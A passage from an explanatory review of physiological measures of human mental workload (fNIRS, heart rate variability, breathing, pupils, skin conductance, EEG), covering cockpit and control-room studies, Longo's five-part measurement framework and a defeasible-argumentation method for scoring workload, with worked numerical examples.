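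In functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), the light passes through the scalp twice, and blood flow in the scalp also changes during a task. Kirilina, Jelzow and colleagues (2012), in *The physiological origin of task-evoked systemic artefacts in functional near infrared spectroscopy*, warn that researchers can mistake these changes for brain activity. Researchers can correct for them by adding detectors so close to the light source that they pick up only the scalp, then subtracting that signal. They can also compare oxygenated and deoxygenated haemoglobin. Yamada, Umeyama and Matsuda (2012), in *Separation of fNIRS Signals into Functional and Systemic Components*, assume that brain activity moves the two in opposite directions, while body movement and general changes in circulation move them in the same direction. On that assumption, if both rise together, the cause is probably not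 mental work.

fNIRS tolerates speech and small movements fairly well, which suits control rooms. But its response may level off. Diarra, Theurel and Paty (2025), in *Systematic review of neurophysiological assessment techniques and metrics for mental workload evaluation*, describe an air traffic control study in which fNIRS readings reached a plateau while the controllers' own workload ratings kept rising. They also cite evidence that the prefrontal response shrinks with practice, so the same reading can mean different things in a trainee and an expert.

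### Heart rate and heart rate variability

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the chest. Photoplethysmography, a cheaper method, shines light into a finger, earlobe or wrist and detects the pulse of blood, which reaches a fingertip about 0.2 seconds after the heartbeat. Both methods measure the time between beats. Within a beat or two of the start of mental effort, the parasympathetic branch slows the heart less, and sympathetic activity speeds it up over several seconds. As a result, the heart beats faster and usually more evenly.

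A common measure of heart rate variability is the root mean square of successive differences (RMSSD), which mostly reflects parasympathetic control:

RMSSD = √(sum of squared differences between neighbouring intervals ÷ number of differences).

If four heartbeats come at 0, 0.80, 1.65 and 2.43 seconds, the three intervals between them are 800, 850 and 780 milliseconds. The differences between successive intervals are 50 and −70. Their squares, 2,500 and 4,900, average 3,700, and the square root of that average, about 61 milliseconds, is the RMSSD (root mean square of successive differences). If the task gets harder and the intervals become 700, 710 and 690, the differences are 10 and −20, RMSSD falls to about 16 milliseconds, and heart rate rises from 74 to 86 beats a minute.

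Real recordings need more than four beats. *The effectiveness of time domain and nonlinear heart rate variability metrics* cites evidence that 30 seconds of ECG is enough for RMSSD. The sensor must also detect every beat accurately. If it misses the third beat in the first example, the intervals become 800 and 1,630 ms and RMSSD rises to 830 ms. A wristband that slips while an operator types can therefore raise RMSSD and make the operator look relaxed when they are under strain.

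Researchers disagree about whether heart rate or its variability is the better marker of workload. Diarra and colleagues consider variability more sensitive. *The Validity of Physiological Measures to Identify Differences in Intrinsic Cognitive Load* reached the opposite conclusion from 11 experiments with heart and breathing measures, and found variability "totally ineffective on simulation tasks". Sources also disagree about whether variability rises or falls with workload. Luzzani, Buraioli and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Physiological Measures for Mental Workload Assessment in Aviation*, list RMSSD, a measure of variability, as rising with workload, although most studies report a fall and their own table shows closely related measures falling.

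Physical activity is the most obvious confound. Diarra and colleagues report heart-rate bands for workload proposed in a study of machine-industry workers, who were also doing physical labour. The bands put 70 to 100 beats a minute as low workload and 100 to 125 as moderate. Mental work at a desk may change heart rate by only a few beats a minute, so an overloaded supervisor could easily stay in the "low" band.

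Heart rate and its variability also change with time. In *Cognitive tasks elicit mental fatigue and impair subsequent physical task endurance*, people doing a 2-back or Stroop task had faster and less variable heartbeats than a control group, but heart rate slowed and variability rose in all the groups as the session went on. A monitor that compares each reading with the start of a shift could therefore register falling workload when the operator has merely settled down.

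### Breathing

A stretchy chest strap records each breath. The brainstem sets the rhythm of breathing, but higher brain areas can change it, and mental effort slightly increases the body's need for oxygen. *Respiratory Changes in Response to Cognitive Load* (Grassmann, Vlemincx and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 54 experiments and found that people breathe faster under cognitive load, and faster still when the task gets harder. The depth of each breath did not change consistently.

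Most of the increases in breathing rate that Grassmann and colleagues could convert to a standard scale were large, at 0.8 standard deviations or more. But they calculated effect sizes only for significant changes, which exaggerates the typical effect, and most of these changes came from comparing a task with rest. The increase during one vigilance task, which is closer to supervising automation, was a negligible 0.12.

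Speech is the main difficulty, because talking interrupts normal breathing. Four experiments in the review compared silent and spoken versions of a task. One found faster breathing only when people spoke, while two found it only when they stayed silent. For a controller who is often on the radio, breathing rate may reflect talking more than workload.

Speech and slow breathing also disturb some measures of heart rate variability. Many researchers divide slow fluctuations in heart rate (0.04 to 0.15 Hz) by fast ones (0.15 to 0.4 Hz) and treat a rise in the ratio as a sign of load or stress. Breathing normally contributes to the fast band, but *Neural and cardiorespiratory responses in vocalization and slow breathing* (2026) points out that breathing slower than nine breaths a minute (0.15 Hz) contributes to the slow band instead, which can raise the ratio even in someone who is calm.

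### Pupils, blinks and gaze

An infrared camera on a screen or a pair of glasses can record pupil diameter, blinks and gaze direction. The pupil widens under mental effort partly because the locus coeruleus, a small cluster of cells in the brainstem, inhibits the parasympathetic pathway that narrows it. The widening begins within about a second. Van der Wel and van Steenbergen (2018), in *Pupil dilation as an index of effort in cognitive control tasks*, found that pupils typically widened when people had to hold more in memory, switch between tasks or suppress an automatic response.

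Light affects pupil size much more than workload does. A supervisor's pupils will narrow when they turn from a dark radar display to a white web page, whatever their workload. Laboratories can keep brightness constant, but the brightness of an ordinary computer screen changes with every window the operator opens. Older people also tend to have smaller pupils, and in one memory experiment their pupils did not respond to load while they searched for remembered items.

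Pupils may stop widening once a task exceeds a person's capacity. In *Task-evoked pupillometry provides a window into the development of short-term memory capacity*, adults heard 11 digits, and their pupils widened up to the ninth and then levelled off. Children heard nine digits, and their pupils stopped widening at the sixth and then shrank. In *Pitch Discrimination in Musicians and Non-Musicians*, musicians' pupils widened more as the task became harder and their accuracy fell from 96 to 65 percent. When accuracy dropped further, their pupils responded less.

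One explanation for the drop is that people have no more effort to give. Another is that they give up. Van der Wel and van Steenbergen offer some support for the second, noting that the timing of the drop probably depends on whether the instructions tell people to keep rehearsing. Under either explanation, pupil size follows the effort a person makes rather than the demand they face, so a medium-sized pupil could mean that an operator has a manageable task or has stopped trying to keep up.

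Blinks interrupt vision, so people tend to blink less when they have a lot to look at. Luzzani and colleagues describe a flight experiment in which ten pilots blinked less during visually demanding segments. But in another experiment, blinking increased with cognitive load. The kind of load probably matters, since blinking interferes little with working something out in one's head. Blinks are infrequent, so a stable rate takes a minute or more to measure.

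Gaze measures include how long the eyes rest on one point and how unpredictably they move. Diarra and colleagues report that both usually increase with workload, although some studies disagree about unpredictability. Both also depend heavily on what is on the screen. For example, a new alarm will draw the eyes even if it is easy to deal with.

### Skin conductance, skin temperature and cortisol

Sweat makes skin conduct electricity better. Two electrodes on the fingers or palm pass a tiny current and record the conductance. The signal has a slowly drifting level and brief peaks that typically start one to three seconds after an event. Only the sympathetic nervous system controls the sweat glands, so skin conductance is a fairly pure measure of arousal, but arousal has many causes besides mental workload. In one of the industrial studies that Diarra and colleagues reviewed, researchers used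 heart rate variability to track mental effort and skin conductance to track stress.

Skin temperature changes more slowly. Sympathetic activity narrows small blood vessels, which can cool the nose and hands. A thermal camera can detect the change in the nose without touching the person, but room temperature easily masks it. The hormone cortisol, measured in saliva, is slower still, peaking roughly 20 minutes or more after a stressful event. Diarra and colleagues found two workplace studies of cortisol, among office workers and power-plant technicians, and neither found a significant link with workload.

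### Telling stress from workload

Stress is harder to rule out than light or movement because it works through the same nerves as effort. Grassmann and colleagues note that people under stress are anxious or frustrated, while those under mental load may even enjoy the task, but both states can cause a fast heartbeat, wide pupils and sweaty palms. An operator who has just been reprimanded might show all three while watching an empty screen. Diarra and colleagues recommend giving people an anxiety questionnaire alongside the sensors, which helps in a study but not in minute-by-minute monitoring.

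The table compares the signals for a seated operator. The last column gives a judgement based on how often the main confound would arise in an ordinary control room or office.

| Signal | Speed | Intrusiveness | Main confound | Suitability for desk work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fNIRS | Several seconds | High: headband or cap | Blood flow in the scalp | Fair for short sessions |
| Heart rate | Seconds | Low: chest strap or wristband | Physical activity and stress | Good for arousal, poor for identifying its cause |
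| RMSSD | About 30 seconds or more | Low: chest strap or wristband | Breathing and missed beats | Fair when the person sits still |
| Breathing rate | Several breaths | Low: chest strap | Speech | Fair for silent work, poor for radio work |
| Pupil diameter | About a second | Very low: camera | Light | Poor unless brightness is steady |
| Blinks and gaze | A minute or more for stable rates | Very low: camera | Content and layout of the screen | Fair if the display changes little |
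| Skin conductance | Seconds for peaks, minutes for level | Moderate: electrodes on the hand | Stress and heat | Fair, but electrodes hinder typing |
| Skin temperature | Minutes | Low: camera or small sensor | Room temperature | Poor |
| Cortisol | 20 minutes or more | High: repeated saliva samples | Stress and time of day | Unsuitable for live monitoring |

### Evidence from workplaces

Diarra and colleagues searched for studies published up to March 2023 that used physiological measures of workload in real or near-real working conditions. They included only studies of workers or close equivalents, such as cadets, and excluded driving. They found 35 studies, about 70 percent of which appeared after 2016, as wearable sensors became common. Some took place in realistic simulators. Industry accounted for 34 percent of the studies, aviation for 17 percent and office work for only 9 percent,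 so the review has less evidence on the jobs most like supervising software.

One of the most relevant studies followed 16 operators in an urban traffic control centre, whose job was mainly monitoring. When traffic became denser, their heart rate rose, their RMSSD fell and their shoulder muscles tensed. In a study of office work, RMSSD also fell under high load, but heart rate did not change significantly.

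The review is too generous in concluding that nearly all the signals it covers can be useful, with cortisol the main exception. It lists which measures changed significantly without pooling the size of the changes, and it calls voice features "effective" based on a single study of air traffic controllers. *A Systematic Review of Physiological Measures of Mental Workload*, an earlier and larger count, found significant associations with workload 76 percent of the time for heart and circulation measures, 73 percent for EEG and 67 percent for eye movements. These figures are close together, and they don't show that any of the signals can track one worker's workload through a shift.

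### The German cockpit studies

*Examining physiological parameters of mental workload in the cockpit* (Hamann, Kneffel and colleagues, 2026) compared many of these signals in the same people. Fourteen airline pilots flew an Airbus A320 simulator at the German Aerospace Center for about an hour. The researchers had recruited 16 but excluded two for sleepiness. The pilots heard a new heading about every 22 seconds and, depending on the difficulty level, had to set the heading from zero, one, two or three commands earlier. They also had to correct the aircraft's altitude. They did each level twice, for about five minutes each time, while sensors recorded EEG, fNIRS, ECG, blood pressure, breathing, skin conductance, skin temperature and gaze.

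With four levels there are six pairs to tell apart. The markers separated them as follows:

- deoxygenated haemoglobin over the left prefrontal cortex: five pairs, all except 0-back and 1-back;
- heart rate: four pairs;
- theta at the frontal midline: three pairs;
- breathing rate and skin conductance: one pair each;
- RMSSD, skin temperature and gaze: none.

Heart rate rose by about 8 beats a minute from the easiest level to the hardest. Hamann and colleagues also report that heart rate variability separated four pairs of levels, but the measure they used is the average interval between beats, which is just another way to express heart rate. The gaze result may come from the instructions, which specified exactly which displays pilots should use at every level. The paper does not report pupil size.

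The lead of fNIRS over heart rate and EEG comes largely from the statistics. Making many comparisons produces some positive results by chance, and Hamann and colleagues corrected for this more leniently with fNIRS than with the other signals. Applying the lenient correction to the published figures for heart rate and theta gives five significant pairs for each, the same five as for deoxygenated haemoglobin. Heart rate measured with a chest strap may therefore have done about as well as fNIRS.

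Oxygenated haemoglobin was less reliable. On the right side it fell from 0-back to 1-back, when it should have risen, and did not distinguish the easiest level from the hardest. Hamann and colleagues suspect interference from general circulation or from the infrared light of the eye-tracking glasses. In their discussion they nevertheless name left oxygenated haemoglobin as the best fNIRS measure, which contradicts their results.

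The study does support the main argument for using markers, which is that they can detect extra load while performance still looks steady. The pilots' accuracy fell significantly only at 3-back, but heart rate, theta and deoxygenated haemoglobin had already changed between 0-back and 2-back. However, these changes were averages over 14 people and ten minutes of data per level, and judging one pilot's load at one moment is far harder.

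Hamann and Carstengerdes, in *Windows into the mind* (2026), review two earlier simulator experiments that tested whether such changes are specific to workload. In the first, 35 people did a similar flying task at four levels of difficulty for about 45 minutes. In the second, the difficulty stayed moderate for 90 minutes so that people became tired while their workload stayed constant. Frontal theta rose in both experiments, consistent with its known response to fatigue. The fNIRS results on fatigue were inconclusive.

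### What extra sensors add

Combining signals helps in some studies and not in others. In the 35-person experiment, EEG and fNIRS together separated all four levels, but neither did so alone. In a study of construction workers that Diarra and colleagues describe, a model identified cognitive load with 72 percent accuracy from EEG and 60 percent from pulse and skin conductance. They give the accuracy for all three signals combined as 86 percent in most places and 78 percent in another, so the gain over EEG alone was either 14 or 6 percentage points.

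Hogervorst, Brouwer and van Erp (2014), in *Combining and comparing EEG, peripheral physiology and eye-related measures*, recorded 14 people doing the n-back task while controlling for body movement and what people saw. EEG was the best marker of workload, followed by eye measures and then by heart, breathing and skin measures. No combination significantly beat the best single sensor, though with so few people, the experiment could have missed a small benefit from combining sensors.

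Hamann and colleagues argue for combining sensors in the cockpit but did not test a combined model. Their results give limited reason to expect much from one, because the three best markers all failed to separate 0-back from 1-back, although the pilots' own ratings did so easily. Only right-sided oxygenated haemoglobin separated the two, and it changed in the wrong direction.

A second body sensor is most useful when it has different weaknesses from the first. Adding skin conductance to heart rate does little to rule out stress, because stress affects both. Hamann and Carstengerdes suggest adding information about the flight instead, such as its duration, the weather, radio traffic and system failures. If frontal activity and heart rate rise as failure messages appear, workload is a likely cause. The same frontal activity after several uneventful hours is more likely to reflect fatigue.

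## Longo's five-part framework for combining measures

A pilot's brain signals are easier to interpret if the researcher knows what was happening during the flight. Luca Longo, a computer scientist in Dublin, extended this idea in a 2022 survey with Wickens and two other human factors researchers, Gabriella Hancock and P. A. Hancock. The survey proposes a new definition of mental workload and a general framework for measuring it, with five parts: physiological signals, measurements of the surroundings, task performance, continuous recording and self-report. *Corrigendum* (Longo, Wickens and colleagues, 2022) later corrected Gabriella Hancock's name and the order of the authors but did not change the science.

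### The literature behind the framework

Longo and colleagues searched Google Scholar for "mental workload" and "cognitive workload", which returned about 342,000 and 311,000 results. They screened the titles and abstracts of the first 1,000 for each term and dropped works that mentioned workload without defining, measuring or evaluating it. Searching the reference lists of the remaining works added more than 500 articles. They decided that a systematic review was not feasible and judged their selection representative. The selection probably leans towards well-known papers, because Google Scholar tends to rank heavily cited work first.

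The survey found that researchers seldom used self-report, performance and physiological measures together. They used physiological measures alone more often than either of the other two alone. The most common pair was self-report and performance, which are easy to compare because a study usually has one score for each at the end of the task. Physiological signals are harder to match with a final score because they change every second. Studies that used all three classes became more common only in the 15 years or so before the survey.

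Longo and colleagues think this is one reason why the field has no reliable general framework. That is plausible, but the survey only shows that researchers seldom combined the three classes. It doesn't show that researchers who combined them measured workload any better.

### The definition and its seven components

Many of the 68 definitions in the survey compare the resources a person has with those a task requires, but in different ways. Suppose an operator has 10 units of some mental resource and the task needs 6. One group of definitions takes the difference, 4 units. Another takes the share of the resource that is in use, 60 percent, and a third takes the ratio of available to required resources, about 1.7. As the task gets harder, the share rises while the difference and the ratio fall.

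The new definition is closest to the share. It describes mental workload as how far a person activates a limited pool of resources while working on a main task over time. The person meets the task's fixed demands with effort and attention, and both their own characteristics and unpredictable outside events affect the result. Longo and colleagues divide this into seven components:

- **A, activation:** how far the person's resources are in use.
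- **B, the pool of resources:** everything the person can draw on, with a limit on each resource.
- **C, the primary task over time:** the main job, which researchers should follow from moment to moment.
- **D, environment and situation:** outside influences that the person does not control, such as noise.
- **E, internal characteristics:** skill, experience and motivation, which the definition treats as fixed during the task.
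- **F, static task demands:** what the task requires, also fixed.
- **G, effort and attention:** what the person puts in, which can rise and fall.

Component D accounts for differences in workload when the task stays the same. In the survey's example, students in a noisy classroom probably have a higher workload than students doing the same lesson in a quiet one.

The survey criticises most earlier definitions for overlooking overload, but its own definition cannot distinguish mild from severe overload. No one can use more than 100 percent of a finite pool of resources. If an operator has 10 units, a task that needs 12 and a task that needs 20 both produce the maximum workload, although the operator would fall much further behind on the second. Either the difference between available and needed units (−2 or −10) or their ratio (0.83 or 0.5) would distinguish the two tasks.

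### The five parts

*Physiological signals.* Researchers record brain and body signals throughout the task to estimate how active the person's resources are. Longo and colleagues suggest that EEG could also help identify which resources are active, if an algorithm estimates where in the brain the signals come from. Researchers could compare the result with the Workload Profile, a questionnaire with separate questions about each resource in Wickens's theory.

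The framework treats these signals as independent variables. In an experiment, an independent variable is normally something the researcher sets, such as the number of aircraft. Researchers measure an operator's heart rate but don't set it, so "predictor" would be a better word. The distinction matters because Longo and colleagues expect the framework to reveal cause and effect. A hard task can speed up an operator's heart and slow their responses without the fast heartbeat causing the slow responses. To establish a cause, researchers would have to deliberately change the task or the surroundings and measure the effect.

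*Environmental measures.* Inexpensive sensors can record noise, light and temperature, and a phone system can log interruptions. These measurements are also predictors. They help researchers tell whether a change in the signals came from the main task or from a distraction.

*Task performance.* Response times, errors and completion times are the dependent variables, the outcomes the model is meant to predict. Longo and colleagues consider them the closest objective measures to ground truth, the outcome against which researchers train or test a model. However, Oppelt, Foltyn and Lang-Richter (2025) point out in *REVELIO* that performance measures depend heavily on the task. A ten-second response may be slow in one control room and fast in another. The survey calls for a catalogue of performance measures from a wide range of real jobs, which would make results easier to compare.

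In *continuous recording*, researchers measure the signals, the surroundings and performance over the same period to see whether a change in one comes before a change in another. This requires some care because the signals respond at different speeds.

*Self-report.* The operator answers questions before the task about characteristics such as motivation, and afterwards about how much effort and attention the task took. The operator isn't questioned during the task because that would interrupt the work. Oppelt and colleagues note that even the Instantaneous Self-Assessment, a quick rating designed for use during a task, is an interruption.

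Self-reports serve mainly as a cross-check. If they conflict with the signals, researchers form and test a hypothesis about why. Longo and colleagues would keep only the hypotheses that do best on sensitivity, diagnosticity, reliability and validity.

### Personal bounds from global field power

To make EEG readings comparable between people, Longo and colleagues propose giving each person an upper and a lower bound for activation. One way they suggest is to use global field power, which describes how much the voltage varies across the scalp at a single moment. *Spontaneous Necker-cube reversals may not be that spontaneous*, a study of perception, defines it as the standard deviation across electrodes:

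global field power = √(sum of squared differences between each electrode's voltage and the average voltage ÷ number of electrodes).

If four electrodes read 7, 1, −1 and −7 microvolts, their average is 0 and the squared differences from it add up to 100. Global field power is then √(100/4) = 5 microvolts. Repeating the calculation for every sample gives a curve, and according to *Predicting Motor Imagery BCI Performance Based on EEG Microstate Analysis*, its peaks mark when the electrical field is strongest.

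Longo and colleagues suggest recording a person during a task, then using the average height of the peaks as the upper bound and the average height of the troughs as the lower one. They say that researchers can then normalise the bounds to compare people, but give no formula. The simplest would be:

activation = (reading − lower bound) ÷ (upper bound − lower bound).

Suppose one operator has bounds of 2 and 10 microvolts and a current reading of 6. Her activation is (6 − 2)/(10 − 2) = 0.5. A colleague with bounds of 1 and 5 and a reading of 4 has an activation of (4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.75. His raw reading is lower than hers, but closer to his own upper bound.

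One problem with this proposal is that global field power changes much faster than workload does. It ignores whether a voltage is positive or negative, so an alpha rhythm of 10 cycles a second can produce about 20 peaks a second. The average peak and trough therefore show how far the signal swings within a fraction of a second, not the range between a person's lightest and heaviest workload. If researchers average the readings over several seconds and take the bounds from the same recording, the result will be near the middle of the range however hard the person is working. They would need a separate calibration session that ran from rest to very hard work, and the survey doesn't describe one.

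A stronger field also doesn't necessarily mean more mental work. A strong alpha rhythm raises global field power, but alpha is strongest when a person relaxes. In *Modulation of brain alpha rhythm and heart rate variability by attention-related mechanisms*, alpha power at the back of the head dropped sharply during mental, reading and finger-movement tasks, then recovered when people relaxed. An operator resting with closed eyes might therefore score near the upper bound.

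Calculating global field power separately for each frequency band would help with the second problem, because high theta could then count towards high workload and high alpha towards low workload. Ronca, Castagneto Gissey and colleagues calculated it this way for surgical teams in *Mutual information-based teamwork evaluation in real-world environments* (2025), with theta, alpha and beta bands fitted to each person's alpha peak.

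### One shift in a control room

The following example applies all five parts to an electricity dispatcher working from 14:00 to 22:00. The figures are invented, but the shift follows the pattern that dispatchers described to Rey-Becerra and colleagues, with long quiet periods and a sudden network failure.

In an earlier session, the researchers recorded the dispatcher's frontal theta at rest and during a severe simulated failure to set its personal bounds. Before the shift, the dispatcher answers questions about their experience, sleep and motivation. During the shift, an EEG headset records theta, a chest strap records heart rate, a microphone records the noise level, and the control software logs the dispatcher's response time to each alarm. A power line fails at 17:10 and the dispatcher takes 40 minutes to deal with it, so the researchers treat the shift as three sub-tasks and ask for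 an effort rating from 0 to 100 after each one.

| | 14:00–17:10 | 17:10–17:50 | 17:50–22:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task | Monitoring | Line failure | Monitoring |
| Theta (0 = lower bound, 1 = upper) | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Heart rate (beats a minute) | 66 | 79 | 67 |
| Noise (decibels) | 45 | 60 | 45 |
| Number of alarms | 4 | 31 | 5 |
| Average response time (seconds) | 9 | 14 | 13 |
| Effort rating | 40 | 85 | 30 |

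The model is meant to predict each response time from the signals and surroundings in the minutes before the alarm. During the failure, theta, heart rate and the effort rating were all high, and responses were slow. High workload is the obvious explanation, but the room was also noisier. The researchers would need data from failures in quieter conditions to tell how much of the delay the noise caused.

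After 17:50 the measures conflicted. Theta remained fairly high, but the dispatcher gave the period the lowest effort rating of the shift. Fatigue may have raised theta, or the evening may have seemed easy compared with the failure. Matthews (2019) suggests more generally that workload ratings may describe how people perceive themselves and be only loosely related to brain activity.

Under the framework, the researchers would look for an explanation and test it on more shifts, rather than average the two measures or let one overrule the other. If time on duty raised theta, it should be just as high on evenings without a failure. If the failure raised it, theta should be higher only after a failure and should gradually return to normal. The slower responses suggest a real change, but an average of five response times is weak evidence.

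This procedure is useful for research, but it doesn't help a shift manager who has to decide at 19:00 whether the dispatcher needs a break. The effort rating for that period won't be available until 22:00, and the framework has no rule for acting on the signals alone.

### Missing weights and scarce outcomes

The framework is a research programme, not a finished instrument. It has no single formula for workload, no weights for combining signals and no threshold for overload. The choice of weights can reverse a result. Suppose an operator scores 0.8 on theta and 0.4 on heart rate in the morning, then 0.5 and 0.6 in the afternoon. With equal weights, workload is higher in the morning (0.60 against 0.55), but if heart rate counts for 70 percent, workload is higher in the afternoon (0.57 against 0.52).

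Researchers who combine measures have to choose the weights themselves. Ronca and colleagues, for instance, gave equal weight to operating time, the amount of material used and the patient's rating of the outcome when they scored each surgical team's performance. The survey's four criteria for choosing between hypotheses don't determine the weights, because a measure may do well on one criterion and badly on another. Heart rate, for example, can be sensitive to workload but indicate little about its source.

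In principle, researchers can learn the weights from data by finding the ones that best predict performance, but people who mostly watch produce little performance to predict. In the example, the two monitoring periods last 7 hours and 20 minutes in total. A reading every 30 seconds would give 880 values for each signal, but the dispatcher responded to only nine alarms. Over three-quarters of the response times come from the 40 minutes of the failure, so the weights would mainly reflect emergencies. Researchers could add test alarms, but these would work like a secondary task and could disturb the main job.

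More performance data would not fully solve the problem, because operators can keep their performance steady by trying harder. The survey acknowledges that performance on the main task is an inadequate measure of workload, partly because people change their strategies, yet the framework uses it as the outcome. A model trained this way might give no weight to a real rise in theta because response times did not change, even though that rise could be an early warning that the operator was running out of spare capacity.

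### Static demands in a changing job

Longo and colleagues acknowledge that the demands of real tasks can change, but they treat demands as static because researchers usually design the tasks they study and can control them. If a task's demands do change, researchers should split it into sub-tasks at those points.

This works well in a laboratory, where the experimenter knows when the task becomes harder. However, the survey also recommends collecting data in real working conditions, where demands often change gradually. If air traffic builds up from 25 to 55 aircraft an hour over a morning, there is no obvious place to divide the task. A new sub-task for each aircraft would last a minute or two, which is too short for some markers and would require constant ratings. With a new sub-task every hour, demand could change considerably within each one. Because the model treats demand as constant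 within a sub-task, it would have to attribute the resulting change in workload to the operator or the surroundings.

In *Modeling cognitive load as a self-supervised brain rate with electroencephalography* (2022), published three months after the survey, Longo criticises many existing models for ignoring how load changes within a task. The survey's definition allows workload to vary from moment to moment. But unless researchers also record how demand changes, they can't tell whether workload rose because the job got harder or because the operator was struggling with the same job.

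The definition also treats the operator's characteristics, including motivation, as fixed during a task. This is reasonable for skill over a 20-minute experiment, but over an eight-hour shift motivation can fade and alertness may change. Rey-Becerra and colleagues tested separate groups of volunteers at 10:00, 13:00 and 16:00. The morning group felt more energetic after multitasking than before, while the late-afternoon group did not. A single questionnaire at the start of a shift would miss such differences, so a control room would need to repeat it or use a marker of alertness.

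The boundary between task demands and situational factors is also unclear. A network failure is unpredictable and outside the dispatcher's control, which makes it a situational factor, but dealing with it is the dispatcher's job, which makes it a task demand. Two teams could classify the same failure differently and get different results from the same data.

### How researchers have used the definition

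Some researchers have adopted the definition without the full framework. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) compares chat assistants and graphical displays that help people make decisions in industrial tasks. It uses the definition because research on human-computer interaction had no standard one.

Rey-Becerra and colleagues measured three of the components. They measured activation with a checklist of adjectives such as "lively" and "tense", the pool of resources with the Workload Profile, and attention with a questionnaire about flow, the experience of being absorbed in an activity. Their 96 volunteers, none of them professional dispatchers, did either an easy or a hard version of MATB, once with a single task and once with three tasks together.

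Multitasking raised the Workload Profile ratings for all eight resources. Making the tasks harder raised only the visual and manual ratings. This is some evidence that the questionnaire can help identify the source of workload, though the volunteers also reported using speech when no task required them to speak.

Flow is a questionable measure of attention because the questionnaire also asks about enjoyment and whether the task suits the person's skills. A dispatcher who concentrates hard on an emergency might therefore score low. The question closest to attention, whether people had thought of nothing else during the task, had the weakest link to the rest (a loading of 0.20, where 1 would be a perfect match). The experiment also recorded no physiological signals, so it could not test the framework's central idea of checking signals against self-reports.

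The surgical study by Ronca and colleagues comes closer to providing the data the framework requires, although its purpose was to measure teamwork. Eight teams of four wore EEG headsets during real hernia operations. An expert observer rated them every five minutes, the surgical staff filled in NASA-TLX afterwards, and the researchers recorded operating time, materials and patients' ratings. The teamwork index they calculated from the EEG correlated with the conventional measures at 0.62 or more. This suggests researchers can collect all three classes of measure during demanding work. But eight teams are very few, and the correlations concern teamwork, so they don't show that the signals can predict one person's performance.

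In *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025) ask whether mental workload exists as a distinct state at all. If it does, signals, ratings and performance should largely agree, and a conflict between them needs an explanation. If "workload" is just a convenient name for whatever a particular scale measures, a heart-rate score and a questionnaire score need not agree. Babaei and colleagues think the evidence favours the second view, because different measures often diverge. Longo's framework uses self-reports as a cross-check, which makes sense only if workload is a distinct state, but its attempt to predict performance could still be useful either way.

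Bartolomei, Gervasi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating mental workload*, start from the ISO 10075 distinction between outside influences on a person (mental stress) and their immediate effect (mental strain). They then separate the effects of strain into states such as mental fatigue, monotony and reduced vigilance, rather than using a single scale of activation. For each short-term state, they set out how different measures should change. This could be more useful than one workload score for an operator who mostly watches, because mental fatigue calls for rest, while a change of task can relieve monotony. But the approach depends on measures that can tell the states apart, and frontal theta, for example, rises with both workload and fatigue.

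## Computing workload by argument and by neural network

The five-part scheme has no formula for turning its measurements into a workload score. Longo has tried two ways of computing such a score. In the first, an expert writes down what each piece of evidence suggests about workload, and a program resolves the conflicts. In the second, a neural network learns from EEG recordings without expert rules or workload labels.

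### Conclusions that new evidence can overturn

If someone takes a long time over a task, their workload was probably high. If we then learn that their phone kept ringing, the long time is only weak evidence of high workload. Logicians call this reasoning defeasible because a new fact can remove a conclusion as well as add one. A weighted average such as NASA-TLX can't work this way, because each rating adds its share to the total regardless of the other ratings.

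Longo (2014), in *Formalising Human Mental Workload as a Defeasible Computational Concept*, built a method of assessing workload on defeasible reasoning. It has five steps:

1. A designer writes arguments. Each leads from a premise, such as "high mental demand", to one of four bands on a scale from 0 to 100: underload, the lower and upper parts of a comfortable range, and overload. The designer also sets the two redlines on either side of the comfortable range. In Longo's version of NASA-TLX they are at 33 and 66.
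2. The designer marks conflicts between arguments as attacks. Two arguments with incompatible conclusions attack each other (a rebuttal). A special circumstance can also break the link between another argument's premise and its conclusion (an undercut), and this attack goes only one way.
3. The program takes one person's data and works out how true each premise is, from 0 to 1. It drops arguments that are barely true, and attacks from arguments much weaker than their targets.
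4. A rule called a semantics selects the arguments that survive. The program accepts an argument once it has rejected everything that attacks it, and rejects an argument once it has accepted something that attacks it.
5. The program converts the surviving arguments into scores and averages them.

The fourth step leaves a choice when two arguments attack each other and nothing else resolves the conflict. The cautious "grounded" semantics accepts neither. The "preferred" semantics finds sets of arguments that can be accepted together and are as large as possible, so it may return one set with the first argument and another with the second.

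The third step is ambiguous. In the thesis's example, an argument with a truth of 0.3 is too weak to attack one with a truth of 0.8, but the attack would succeed under the formal definition.

### A case with three arguments

Longo illustrates the method with three arguments about a person who has just finished a task:

- **A:** the person is highly skilled, so workload was low.
- **B:** the person took a long time, so workload was high.
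- **C:** there were many interruptions, so the long time is no reason to think workload was high.

Suppose that skill scores 90 out of 100, completion time 85 and interruptions 80, and that anything from 70 upwards counts as high. Longo, Rizzo and Dondio (2020), in *Examining the Modelling Capabilities of Defeasible Argumentation and non-Monotonic Fuzzy Reasoning*, give a simple way to convert such figures into workload, which is to stretch the range of the premise over the range of the conclusion. More skill should mean less workload, so skill from 70 to 100 corresponds to workload from 33 down to 0:

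score for A = 33 × (100 − 90) ÷ (100 − 70) = 11.

(The published formula contains an absolute value, presumably by mistake, that would make this −11.) For B, both ranges run from 70 to 100, so its score is 85.

Before anyone mentions the interruptions, A and B contradict each other. The grounded semantics accepts neither and gives no score. The preferred semantics returns two sets, one containing A and the other containing B. The sets are the same size, so the 2020 method averages their scores and gets (11 + 85)/2 = 48.

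The thesis would choose between the two sets by calculating a strength for each:

strength = accepted arguments ÷ active arguments + average truth of the accepted arguments.

If the truth of "high" rises steadily from 0 at a score of 70 to 1 at a score of 100, A has a truth of 0.67 and B has a truth of 0.5. The set with A then has a strength of 1/2 + 0.67 = 1.17, which is greater than the 1.0 of the set with B, so the result is underload. The same evidence therefore gives a medium workload in one version of the method and a very low one in the other.

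Adding C removes the difficulty. Nothing attacks C, so the program accepts it and rejects B. B was A's only attacker, so the program accepts A as well. Both semantics select the set of A and C. C only cancels B and has no workload score of its own, so the final score is 11.

The score depends on how the designer wrote the rules. Interruptions can add to workload as well as to completion time, and in another of Longo's examples they are a reason to raise the estimate. A designer who wrote C that way would get a much higher score for the same person. Longo sees this as an advantage because other researchers can read the rules, disagree with them and test a different set. But the method only organises an opinion about workload that an expert must already have.

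### Comparisons with NASA-TLX and other kinds of reasoning

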